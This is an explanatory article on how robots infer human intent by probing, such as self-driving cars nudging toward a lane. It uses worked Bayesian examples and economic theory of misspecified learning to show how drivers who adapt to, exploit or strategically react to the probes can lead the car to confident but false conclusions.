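# Misleading intent inference when people adapt to or exploit a robot's probing

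## What does a robot assume about a person when it probes them?

Robots that work among people have to predict what those people will do next. The prediction often depends on something no sensor can measure, such as where a pedestrian is going, what dish a cook has in mind, or how willing a driver is to give way. Intent inference is the branch of robotics that estimates these hidden facts from behaviour. Usually the robot only watches, but sometimes it acts, partly to see how the person reacts.

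In the standard example, a self-driving car on a highway is trying to move into the next lane, where a person is driving alongside. Some drivers will brake to let it in and others never will. If the car stays where it is, both kinds of driver keep their speed, so it can't tell which kind it is next to. If it nudges towards the lane line, a timid driver slows down and an assertive one closes the gap. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced its method with this example, and most later work on the subject builds on that method or is compared with it.

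A probe is an action or question that the robot chooses partly to learn about the person from their reaction. The type is the hidden trait, goal or intent that the robot tries to infer, here timid or assertive. The response model is the probability the robot assumes for each human reaction, given the situation, the robot's own action and the person's type. The belief is the probability the robot currently assigns to each possible type.

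### One nudge, in numbers

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the car's initial belief is that its neighbour is equally likely to be timid or assertive. Its response model gives a timid driver an 80% chance of braking after a nudge and an assertive driver a 20% chance. The car nudges, and the neighbour brakes.

Bayes' rule multiplies each driver type's old probability by the chance that such a driver would react this way. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for timid and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for assertive. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives new probabilities of 80% for timid and 20% for assertive. If the car nudges again and the driver brakes again, the probability of timid rises to 94%, and after a third time to 98%. If the driver had sped up at the second nudge instead, the two reactions would have cancelled out, returning the probability to 50%.

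The update treats the 80 and the 20 as fixed. It divides probability only among the types on the list, and it gives the third braking the same weight as the first, as though the driver had never met the car before. If no type on the list reproduces what the person does, researchers call the response model misspecified. The update will still produce a confident-looking answer, but that answer can be wrong.

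With the same numbers, a robot that scores its actions by expected information gain will nudge. This gain is the expected drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. With two types, entropy is 1 bit at 50/50 and zero when the robot is certain. After the nudge, the robot's belief is 80/20 or 20/80, depending on how the driver reacts. Both have an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.28 bits. If the robot instead stays in its lane, where a timid driver brakes 10% of the time and an assertive one 5%, the expected gain is below 0.01 bits.

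### How the 2016 method chooses a probe

Sadigh and colleagues wanted the car to find such manoeuvres by itself. In principle, it could do so by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, weighing what it would learn from each action against the action's drawbacks. This takes too much computation to do while driving, so they used a simpler calculation that directly rewards the car for reducing the entropy of its belief.

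To evaluate a nudge before making it, the car must predict how each type of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues gave each type its own reward function, a score based on factors such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars. They obtained the general form of these functions by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the score that recorded behaviour seems to maximise. The predicted reaction is the sequence of steering and pedal inputs that maximises the driver's score over the next few moments. The method assumes the driver knows the car's planned movements in advance.

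Real drivers don't know the car's plan in advance. Assuming they do is a simplification that sets up a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the car commits to a plan and the driver chooses the best response to it. Without this assumption, the car would have to compute what the driver expects it to do, which depends on what the car expects the driver to do, and so on with no obvious stopping point.

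Real drivers also do not maximise anything exactly, so the belief update uses a softer rule, in which actions with lower reward are exponentially less likely:

P(reaction | situation, robot's action, type) ∝ exp(reward of that reaction for that type)

In practice, figures like 80% and 20% come from differences in reward scores. If braking scores 1.39 points higher than holding speed for a timid driver, the odds of braking are e^1.39, or about 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. If the two actions score the same, the chance is 50%. The whole response model depends on the reward functions, so an error in those scores leads directly to an error in the robot's belief about the driver.

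The car uses the forecast and the update to search for the sequence of actions that leaves the lowest expected entropy at the end of a short planning horizon, averaging over its current belief about the driver. It replans at every time step as new reactions come in. Sadigh and colleagues also included the ordinary driving reward, including collision avoidance, so that the car would keep clear of other vehicles while probing them, and they set the weight of this reward by experiment. This calculation led the car to nudge into the next lane, brake lightly in front of a follower and inch into an intersection, although nobody had programmed those manoeuvres.

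### What the user study tested

The driver types in the experiment were attentive and distracted, although the paper opens with aggressive and defensive drivers. Sadigh and colleagues modelled a distracted driver by lowering the weight on collision avoidance in the reward function. They recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Across the three manoeuvres, participants encountered a car that probed and a car that only observed. They met each car once while paying attention and once while playing a game on a phone, in a balanced order.

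Averaged over both cars, the probability the car assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for people who were paying attention and 0.34 for people on their phones, so the inference worked to some degree in both states. The probing car assigned a higher probability than the observing car when people were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted, and all the differences were significant at p < .0001. The recorded trajectories explain this, because attentive and distracted people drove much alike when the car merely observed but reacted differently when it nudged or braked.

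This is decent evidence that a probe can reveal a real difference, but weaker evidence about drivers who give way or refuse to. Someone looking at a phone reacts late because they haven't seen the nudge, which is hardly a choice. A driver who has seen the car decides whether to make room for it, and can choose differently the next day. The participants were also told which type of driver to be and had no reason to act otherwise. With eight people in one session, the study could not show how drivers behave once they know the car well.

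### Three assumptions

The first assumption is that a person's type stays constant. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that drivers keep the same style throughout the interaction, and they listed this among their method's limits. In their example of how it could fail, "a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when the robot probes her", so the probing changes the driving style it is meant to measure.

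The car also treats the reaction rule as known and fixed. It receives one reward function per type before the drive begins and never revises it. This is separate from assuming that a driver's type is constant. A driver can be exactly as timid as she was last month and still react differently to the tenth nudge than to the first, because she has learned what the nudges lead to. The car's belief can only move between "timid" and "assertive", so it can't represent a driver who is still timid but used to the car. Sadigh and colleagues conceded that the reward functions might be hard to obtain and might be inaccurate. That caveat applies better to a rule that is wrong from the start than to one that goes out of date.

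Finally, the robot assumes that the person does not reason about why it acts. The modelled driver foresees the car's path perfectly, but the driver's reward depends on positions, speeds and actions and has no term for what the car will conclude. The 2016 list of limits omits this assumption, though it does note that people might not react well to being probed.

The reason for these assumptions is partly computational. The journal version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), first models the encounter as a general game, then lays out the assumptions that reduce it to a problem a car can solve. In the reduced problem, people act approximately optimally, with some noise.

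### The assumptions in later work

Researchers since then have changed the task, the planner and the measure of information. They have mostly kept the three assumptions.

*Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) examines the lane change more closely. Chen and colleagues learned drivers' reactions from data rather than deriving them from a reward function. Ten participants drove every task eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, while an experimenter drove the "robot" car. The response model uses the last few actions of both cars, and its prediction error stopped improving once it covered two steps of history. Chen and colleagues call this an adaptive model of human behaviour, but the modelled driver adapts only to what the other car did a moment ago, so the model cannot represent someone who remembers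 yesterday's encounter. They also held the intention constant within an interaction, and said they planned a human study of what happens when it changes.

They ran 200 simulated drives per scenario. In all of them, the learned response model controlled the human-driven car and the robot planned with a coarse table of that same model, an overlap that recurs in this literature. Probing made the robot faster where probing was safe, but the test's design ensured that the robot's model of the driver was close to correct.

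Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, studied a person who follows an autonomous car and would like to go faster. A car that only observes sees the person matching its speed and concludes that this is the speed they want. Wang and colleagues had the car alternate five seconds of observing with five seconds of probing, each time choosing the actions expected to shift its current belief the most. After 50 seconds, the probing car's best estimate of the driver's desired speed was 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for the observing car and a true value of 25. The simulated driver followed a standard car-following formula that differed from the robot's own response model, so a moderate mismatch did not ruin the estimate. But the driver's parameters never changed. Wang and colleagues suggested relaxing the static human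 model in future work, so that the car could learn how the person adapts.

Researchers seldom state the assumption that people do not think about the robot's purposes. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) state it in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, which extends the 2016 approach from one person to crowds. Their robot moves among people and uses how they walk around it and each other to infer each one's personality on a three-factor scale from psychology. The researchers assume that personality is constant, that it is the only hidden factor behind behaviour, and that "humans will not make decisions to actively influence the robot".

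In Ji and colleagues' simulations, probing cut the uncertainty of the robot's beliefs by 79.9% on average, but the error of its estimates by only 29.2%. With five simulated people in a ring-shaped corridor, the entropy of the probing robot's belief fell to 0.003, meaning it was almost certain, yet its error was less than a quarter lower than that of a robot that did not probe. Some of the remaining error may come from the noise deliberately added to people's movements and from the use of a limited set of representative personalities. Even so, probing can increase a robot's confidence much more than its accuracy, and it did so here even though the simulated people did not remember the robot or try to exploit it.

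The most recent example is *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), in which the type is the person's goal. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a bank of policies, which are rules for how someone pursuing that goal would act. For every situation, it adds up how strongly the policies for different goals disagree about the person's next move. Ghose and colleagues call a situation a critical decision point if this total passes a threshold, and the robot tries to steer the person there. For example, a cook fetches many of the same ingredients for a salad as for a stew, so the robot learns little from watching the fetching. Once everything is on the counter, the cook has to put the kale in either the salad bowl or the stew pan, which reveals the goal. The robot can bring that moment forward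 by finishing the fetching itself.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, where a meal took 18.7 steps on average, this robot caused 0.70 extra steps. The 2016 information-gain method, adapted to the kitchen, caused 7.02 because it tended to commit early to specific actions that did not fit the recipe.

Ghose and colleagues then turned to hide-and-seek, where a person would have every reason to mislead the robot. The simulated hider picks a route at random from the same bank of six to eight policies that the seeker uses for inference. When it spots the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive move, then returns to its original route. The seeker therefore shows itself to trigger the evasion, slips out of sight, and watches which way the hider goes from a critical decision point. On physical robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than a seeker that simply closed the distance.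 In those trials, a researcher steered the hider, following a policy from the bank.

The opponent in this game hides its goal but never fakes one. A child who had played two rounds against this seeker might notice that it vanishes just before it pounces, and make a false turn at that moment to mislead it. No policy in the bank would account for that. Ghose and colleagues state that they assumed people act rationally, make no mistakes and do not change the task, and that a policy bank may not be available in many real settings. Ten years after the first paper, inferring a person's intent from their reaction still depends on much the same assumptions.

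### Adaptation, exploitation and strategic reaction

People can break these assumptions in different ways, and the differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Adaptation is a change in a person's reactions caused by experience of the robot, whatever the motive. For example, a commuter might meet the same model of self-driving car every morning. In the first week she brakes when it nudges towards her. By the third week she has noticed that it usually drifts back, so she holds her speed. She isn't trying to gain anything from the car and is no more assertive than before, but a car with the response model from the worked example will now classify her as assertive. The studies above did not run long enough to show whether people learn a robot's habits in this way.

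Exploitation means using the robot's predictable behaviour for one's own gain and to the robot's disadvantage, with or without any wish to mislead it. For example, a driver in heavy traffic has learned that a self-driving car always reopens the gap in front of it when someone pulls in, so he pulls in whenever he can and gains a place. He would not try this with a human driver who might honk. He doesn't care what the car infers about him, but it will probably infer something, and may then expect him to push in everywhere.

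A person reacts strategically when they choose a reaction for its effect on what the robot will infer. In the 2016 study, the probing car returned to its own lane for safety when drivers seemed distracted. A driver who knew this could notice the nudge but stare straight ahead and keep a steady speed, so that the car would infer he was distracted and give up the lane change. His reaction would still carry information, but about what he wants the car to believe.

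One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the car erased its belief after every encounter and drove the same fixed routine whatever it had seen. The commuter would still hold her speed and the gap-taker would still take the gap, but the driver who feigns distraction would have no reason to pretend. The categories overlap, since he must first have learned how the car treats distracted drivers, which is adaptation, and he uses that knowledge to keep the car out of his lane, which is exploitation. A strategic reaction doesn't have to be hostile. A driver who brakes harder than she needs to, to show the car that it can merge, is also choosing her reaction for its effect on the car's belief, but the belief she gives it is correct.

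## How does a learned reaction become a false conclusion about intent?

The commuter who has stopped braking for nudges is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she is timid and at first gave way to 80% of nudges, as the response model predicts for timid drivers. She now expects the car to back off every time, so she gives way to only 30%. The response model still uses 80% for timid drivers and 20% for assertive ones, and the car starts with even odds on which type she is.

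### Ten nudges

Suppose the car nudges ten times, and she refuses seven times and yields three times, the average result at a 30% yield rate. Under the response model, an assertive driver refuses with probability 0.8 and a timid one with probability 0.2, so each refusal multiplies the odds of "assertive" by 4 and each yield divides them by 4. The three yields cancel three of the refusals, and the remaining four bring the odds to 4⁴ = 256 to 1. The car now estimates a 99.6% probability that she is assertive, although she is as timid as she was on the first day.

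The car would usually reach this false conclusion. If many drivers like her each met ten nudges, it would end up favouring "assertive" for 85% of them, stay at 50/50 for 10%, and favour "timid" for 5%. Shorter encounters can also mislead it. She refuses two nudges in a row about half the time, and two refusals already make the odds 16 to 1 in favour of "assertive".

The mistake matters because the car uses its belief to predict her reaction to things it hasn't tried. Her habit applies only to nudges. If the car signalled and moved across the line, she would have to brake or risk a collision, and she would give way as often as before, say 80% of the time. Suppose the response model uses the same two rates for a real merge as for a nudge. With the odds at 256 to 1, the car predicts a 20% chance that she will let it in. It stays in its lane and perhaps misses its exit, although she would probably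 have made room.

The leader-follower simplification partly explains the false conclusion. The modelled driver responds only to the car's current short plan, which doesn't include the retreat it will make if she refuses to yield. The car plans that retreat in a later round. She therefore brakes when the car starts moving into her lane. The real driver has seen the car retreat many times and responds to the whole pattern. She is no less rational than the timid driver in the model, and she knows more about what the car will do next.

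### An attentive driver who looks distracted

A learned reaction can also mislead a car that is testing whether a driver is paying attention. In the study by Sadigh and colleagues, a missing reaction counts as evidence of distraction. But an attentive driver who has met dozens of harmless nudges may also keep her speed, because she has seen the car and decided that it isn't moving into her lane.

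Suppose the response model has attentive drivers reacting to 90% of nudges and distracted drivers to 20%. A missing reaction is then eight times as likely from a distracted driver (0.8 against 0.1), and a reaction is 4.5 times as likely from an attentive one. If our driver ignores four nudges out of five, the odds that she is distracted come to 8⁴ / 4.5, or about 910 to 1. The estimate is further off after these five nudges than it was after ten with the timid driver. Under this model, attentive drivers almost always react, so each missing reaction counts as strong evidence of distraction.

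A car that mistakes another driver for a distracted one will keep its distance, which wastes time but is cautious. A car can also make the opposite error and overestimate its own driver's attention. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers a vehicle that drives itself for most of a trip and asks its driver to look up from a film before some roadworks. The driver glances at the road and replies that she is ready. Feng points out that she may have glanced because she understood the situation or merely to comply with the request. A driver who has answered the same prompt on fifty trips might glance up out of habit, and the car could hand control to someone who isn't ready.

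Feng argues that an estimate of readiness must account for the exchanges that came before it, and lists separating "revealed from induced behavior" as an open problem. The paper is a conceptual analysis and has no measurements of how often vehicles misread people in this way. Feng also points out that refitting an existing model may be enough if its inputs already capture the relevant differences. The car's response model doesn't meet this condition because its inputs don't include the number of nudges a driver has already seen.

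*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), an overview of the research behind the probing car, describes a related problem. People who know that a robot is learning from them simplify and exaggerate their actions, as a gymnastics coach does when demonstrating a move, so a model of ordinary behaviour no longer fits them. The commuter, however, can stop braking even if she never suspects that the nudges were a test.

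### Why more nudges make it worse

It's natural to hope that enough data would sort this out. To see why it doesn't, we need a measure of how badly each type's predictions fit her behaviour. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(true behaviour ‖ type) = Σ true probability × log₂(true probability / probability predicted for that type)

The sum runs over the possible reactions, here yielding and refusing. The result is zero if the type predicts her behaviour exactly, and it grows as the predictions get worse. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits per observation.

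She actually yields to 30% of nudges and refuses 70%. For "assertive", which predicts 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.8) = 0.04 bits. For "timid", which predicts 80% and 20%, it is 0.84 bits. Neither is zero, so both descriptions are wrong, but "assertive" is much closer to what she does. The difference, 0.8 bits, is the average evidence for "assertive" from each nudge. Ten nudges give 8 bits, and 2⁸ is the 256 from the first calculation.

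Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian learners whose model leaves out the truth. He showed that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to a set of values that depends on the model, the starting belief and the actual behaviour of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give a version for much richer models, in which the belief concentrates near the values with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The learner therefore becomes more and more certain of the closest description its model allows, even if that description is poor.

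A cautious designer might make the car wait for strong evidence before acting, by having it keep nudging until the odds in favour of either driver type reach a set level. The table gives the chance that the car then picks the wrong type, for a timid driver who is new to the car (yielding 80% of the time) and for one who is used to it (30%).

| Odds the car waits for | Its stated probability | Wrong about a timid driver new to the car | Wrong about a timid driver used to the car |
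|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% | 84% |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 93% |
| 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 97% |

The car's error rate with the new driver is exactly what its stated confidence implies. Nudging more times to be cautious makes the car wrong more often about the driver who knows it, because each additional nudge adds evidence for the wrong conclusion. Her behaviour also gives little reason for suspicion, since she refused seven nudges out of ten and an assertive driver would be expected to refuse eight on average.

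With these numbers, a timid driver's change of habit leads the robot to the wrong type in the long run only if their yielding rate falls below 50%. A driver whose rate has dropped to 55% still looks timid, while one at 45% looks assertive. At exactly 50%, the two types fit the driver's behavior equally badly, and the odds wander without ever settling. Berk gave an example of this kind of failure, in which the belief stays within a set but never converges to anything in it.

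These results assume that the source of the data stays the same, but a driver who is still learning changes. Suppose her yielding rate starts at 80% and falls by ten percentage points with each nudge until it reaches 30%. On average, the odds rise to about 5 to 1 for "timid" after three nudges, so a car that stopped then would have been right. The odds start to fall once she yields less than half the time. They favor "assertive" from the eighth nudge and pass 256 to 1 at about the eighteenth.

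### How the car keeps the habit alive

The car also helps to maintain the habit it has misread. Once its belief favours "assertive", a merge seems unlikely to succeed, so the car nudges and returns to its lane, or gives up. Seeing it retreat again gives the driver more reason to expect it to back off and less reason to brake next time. The car then treats her refusal to yield as further evidence that she is assertive.

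The driver and the car each act sensibly given what they have concluded, and each produces the evidence the other relies on, so the loop can continue without either deceiving the other. The driver correctly concludes that the car backs off when she holds her speed, but the car misjudges her because its response model has no entry for a timid driver who expects it to retreat. Adding that entry would let the model represent her behaviour, if the designers knew roughly what such drivers do.

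Deleting the belief after each trip wouldn't stop this cycle either. If many cars run the same software, she brings the habit from one to the next. A car with no record of her starts from even odds, moves to 16 to 1 for "assertive" after two refusals, and retreats, which reinforces her habit.

### The loop as an equilibrium

Economists have studied loops like this one among buyers, sellers and governments that learn with the wrong model. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define a situation that can sustain itself when the learners' models are wrong. Every player must act as well as possible given their belief, and must believe only in the possibilities that best fit the data their behaviour produces. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes this fitting step as choosing the best mapping from actions to outcomes from a set of wrong mappings. An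 ordinary Nash equilibrium, where each player's behaviour is the best reply to the others', requires correct beliefs.

As before, the fit is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but Esponda and Pouzo weight it by how often the player takes each action. It therefore depends mostly on the actions the player takes constantly and not at all on those they never take.

For the lane change, we assume that a successful merge is worth 1 to the car, a refused merge is worth −1, and a nudge followed by a return to the lane is worth 0. A merge then makes sense only if the chance of yielding is above 50%. We also assume that the driver has fixed habits, yielding to 30% of nudges and 80% of real merges.

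If the car only ever nudges, "assertive" fits the driver's responses best, at 0.04 bits against 0.84 for "timid". Under that belief, a merge is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the car is right not to merge. Both conditions hold, and the car can stay in this state indefinitely. If the car always merges instead, the driver gives way 80% of the time, "timid" fits perfectly, and a merge is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Both conditions hold again, but this time the belief is true. The same driver and response model therefore support two stable outcomes, and the car's early actions determine which one it reaches.

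A nudge adds 0.8 bits for "assertive" on average, and a real merge adds 1.2 bits for "timid". If more than two in every five of the car's tests were real merges, the evidence would favour the truth overall and move the car to the other outcome. But a car that believes "assertive" has no reason to run that many. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) later showed that only uniform Berk-Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Roughly, these are the ones in which the action stays best under every belief that fits the data equally well. Both of the car's stable outcomes qualify, since only one type fits best in each.

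An example from Esponda and Pouzo shows the same pattern of accuracy. A monopolist chooses between a price of 2 and a price of 10, and believes that demand follows a straight line. The true line lies outside the range it considers possible. In equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and expects sales of 33.3 at that price, where the truth is 34. It rarely charges 10, and it expects sales of 6.7 at that price, where the truth is 2. The car is also nearly right about nudges, which it makes all the time. It predicts that she will yield to 20% of them, and she yields to 30%. It never tries a real merge, and it predicts that she would yield to 20% of those, where the truth is 80%.

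In another of their examples, which is closer to probing, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches the second. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. But poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, and good ones by worse, because extremes are rare. The instructor, whose model doesn't account for this, concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and becomes too critical. Watching more students doesn't correct the error, because each one seems to confirm it.

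A wrong model can still lead to the right decision if it is accurate about the quantity that the decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who does not realise that her marginal tax rate rises with income. If she models the tax as a fixed amount plus a constant rate, she learns the correct average marginal rate at her own level of effort and works the right amount. If she instead models it as a proportion of income, she mistakes the average rate for the marginal one and works too much. The car's decision depends on how the driver reacts to merges, but all its data are about nudges.

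Economists use the term self-confirming equilibrium for cases where people hold false beliefs about actions they never take, because nothing they see contradicts those beliefs. This can happen even if everyone's model is correct. The car's problem is partly of this kind, but the car also collects new evidence with every nudge and draws false conclusions from it. Esponda and Pouzo stress that a learner with a wrong model can keep its false beliefs even if it never stops experimenting.

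They prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium and that, if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one, though they don't show that it always settles. They also assume that each player treats the environment as stationary and ignores how their own actions affect what others do later. This assumption describes the car well, because its planning has no term for what the driver learns from its retreats.

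### Does the belief settle at all?

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies a learner who chooses actions partly for what they reveal, as a probing car does. The learner considers two possible states of the world, and neither is the true one. Payoffs arrive continuously with random noise, whose level the learner knows. Because the learner considers only two states, the paper gives a complete account of when the belief converges and to what value.

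They start from the same arithmetic as above. The average drift of the log odds equals the difference between the two states' Kullback-Leibler divergences, and it depends on the action. When the learner is nearly certain of a state and takes the action that suits it, the learner can settle on that state permanently if the action produces evidence for it. If the action produces evidence against the state, the learner never settles there. Learning can also stop if the learner adopts an action that reveals nothing about which state is true, because the belief then stops changing.

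In the lane change, a car that is confident the driver is timid merges, and the driver's reactions support that belief. A car that is confident the driver is assertive and keeps nudging gets evidence that the driver is assertive. A car that stops nudging and just drives along learns almost nothing, so its belief stays about the same. All three outcomes are stable, but only the car that merges has the correct belief. When a car starts from even odds, the first few reactions largely determine which outcome it reaches. According to the table, a car that waits for odds of 16 to 1 reaches the wrong conclusion first in 84% of cases.

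Fudenberg and colleagues also analyse a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that pays either a high or a low amount on average, depending on the state. If the true average is closer to the low amount than to the high one, the learner eventually switches to the safe option with probability 1 and never goes back. Consider a car whose only tactic is to nudge and complete the lane change if the driver yields. It expects this to work 80% of the time with a timid driver and 20% with an assertive one. With our commuter it works 30% of the time, which is closer to 20%, so by the same logic the car eventually gives up for good. A more patient car takes longer to give up but still does. Giving up on nudging is reasonable, because it fails most of the time with her, but the car is wrong to conclude that she wouldn't let it merge.

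Beliefs can also cycle for ever. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who has two wrong theories of demand, one favouring a high price and the other a low one. At the high price, sales fit the low-price theory better, and at the low price they fit the high-price theory better. Sales at a middle price give no evidence for either theory. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price and stops learning. A patient seller values information too much to settle there, and keeps switching between the high and low prices. A seller with the same patience and a correct model would learn the truth.

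A driver who resists pressure but yields to politeness could mislead a car in the same way. Suppose she refuses 70% of outright merges and yields to 70% of gentle nudges. A car that believes she is timid tries to merge outright, and she usually refuses. The car then decides she is assertive and goes back to gentle nudges, which she usually accepts, so it decides she is timid again. The weight the car places on gaining information has roughly the same effect as the seller's patience. If that weight is high, the car keeps testing her and never reaches a stable view.

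Fudenberg and colleagues argue that even a sensible learner could see its belief keep swinging without questioning its model, because any sequence of observations, however unlikely, is possible under that model. They add that their analysis can also describe what happens before a learner does check its model. Their results assume that the true payoffs never change, so they apply to the car when the driver's habits are fixed, but not during the weeks when she is acquiring them.

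### What the car expects to learn

The car uses the response model both to choose its probes and to interpret the reactions, so a wrong model also distorts its choice of probes. At even odds, the car calculates that a nudge will reduce the entropy of its belief by 0.28 bits. With our commuter, the entropy falls by exactly that amount whether she yields or refuses, so the probe went as planned by the car's own measure.

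Entropy only measures how certain the belief is. We can measure whether the car has learned anything by the probability it gives to her real type, counting a doubling as a gain of one bit. Suppose she is timid. If she yields, the probability of "timid" rises from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.68 bits. If she refuses, it falls to 20%, a loss of 1.32 bits. For a timid driver who yields 80% of the time, the average is a gain of 0.28 bits, as the car planned. For a timid driver who yields 30% of the time, the average is 0.3 × 0.68 − 0.7 × 1.32, a loss of 0.72 bits. After the ten nudges, the entropy has dropped from 1 bit to 0.04, so the car is almost certain, but the probability of "timid" has fallen from 1/2 to 1/257, a loss of 7 bits. Crowd simulations by Ji and colleagues showed a milder gap, with probing cutting uncertainty far more than it cut error.

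Statisticians face the same problem when they plan experiments. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes expected generalized information gain, which measures the information gained or lost, relative to the true model, when an experiment is planned with a flawed one. It is useful in simulation, where the programmer sets the simulated driver's true behavior. A car on the road can't calculate its loss this way because it doesn't have the true response rates.

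*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains why expected information gain is so fragile. The calculation uses the response model twice, to determine how the belief will change after each reaction and how likely each reaction is. Before the first nudge, the car predicts a 50% chance that our driver will yield, the average of 80% and 20%, but the real figure is 30%. A probe can therefore look highly informative under the model and turn out not to be in practice.

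In the lane change, this distorts the car's choice of probe. The response model uses the same two rates for a nudge and a real merge, so the car expects to gain 0.28 bits from either. It chooses the nudge, which is safer and takes less effort. On average, though, the merge would bring the car's belief 0.28 bits closer to the truth, while the nudge moves it 0.72 bits further away.

Abdulsamad and colleagues respond by planning for the worst case among all behaviours within a set distance of the model. This leads to a weaker belief update, which raises each predicted probability to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a refusal would double the odds of "assertive" instead of quadrupling them, and the ten nudges would give 16 to 1 instead of 256 to 1. The belief would be less overconfident but would still move in the wrong direction.

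*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a 2023 review, considers planned experiments especially sensitive to a wrong model, since the experimenter uses the model both to interpret the data and to decide which data to collect. It warns that adaptive designs occasionally get stuck repeating nearly the same experiment. The car does this with its nudges, then stops testing. Once its odds reach 256 to 1 for "assertive", it has almost no uncertainty left, so it calculates that any further test, including a real merge, would yield less than 0.005 bits. For this driver, a real merge would on average raise the probability of the true type by about 1.2 bits.

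## How much inference error does a wrong human model cause?

The commuter was a severe case, because the response model predicted that she would give way to 80% of nudges and she gave way to only 30%. Many models of people will be less wrong than that, and a designer wants to know whether a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred intent or makes the inference useless.

Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which was used to infer the 2016 car's reward functions from recorded driving. The car's timid and assertive types are two such reward functions, so the results are relevant to the car. But the robots in these studies usually estimate a reward that can take any value in a range, while the car has to choose between two reward functions.

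### A small model error with a large reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares error in the human model with error in the inferred reward. The robot infers the reward that makes the person's recorded actions most probable. Model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for someone with that person's true reward. Reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

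They proved that the inferred reward can be very wrong even when the human model is almost exactly right. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared reward error exceeds half its largest possible value.

In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward setting, also between 0 and 1, makes high or low actions more attractive. The robot sees a single action at 1 and infers a setting near 1, but the person's real setting is near 0. For people with that setting, the model underestimates the probability of actions in a narrow band around 1 by a factor of a billion. The band is so narrow that they still almost never choose an action in it, so the model describes them nearly perfectly. The robot's inference is wrong because the one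 action it saw was in that band.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to occur in exactly the situations the data cover. That argument is fair for people whose quirks have nothing to do with the robot, but weaker for a driver who wants to mislead it.

### When the error stays in proportion

They also found a condition that keeps the reward error bounded. For both the real person and the model, the probability of each action has to be strongly log-concave in the reward setting. This means that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then:

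expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the model error halves the upper bound on the reward error. The condition can fail even in simple tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

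Suppose the car estimated how much the driver prefers braking to holding her speed, instead of choosing between two driver types. A driver who brakes 80% of the time has a true score gap of 1.39 between the two actions. If habit has lowered her rate to 75%, the car estimates 1.10, which is a small error. If habit has lowered it to 30%, the car estimates −0.85 and wrongly concludes that she prefers to hold her speed. The bound allows this large an error because the model error is also large, at 0.84 bits per nudge. A car that chooses between two types can't make a small error, because its choice switches at a braking rate of 50%.

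Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary human failings cause proportionate or catastrophic errors. In an eight-by-four grid, a simulated person heads for a goal worth 3 points or settles for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and slips in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The researchers made this person underestimate the slipping, or undervalue later rewards, by increasing amounts. In a version of Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded observations of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged their thrusters, and others had not finished training. In both tasks, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model and never jumped.

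They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, then gave the robot a series of human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The closer the mixture came to the real players, the smaller the reward error. This result is encouraging for better human models in general, but the policy treats ten people as one average player, and none of them was reacting to a robot trying to infer their intent.

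### Which mistakes are harmless?

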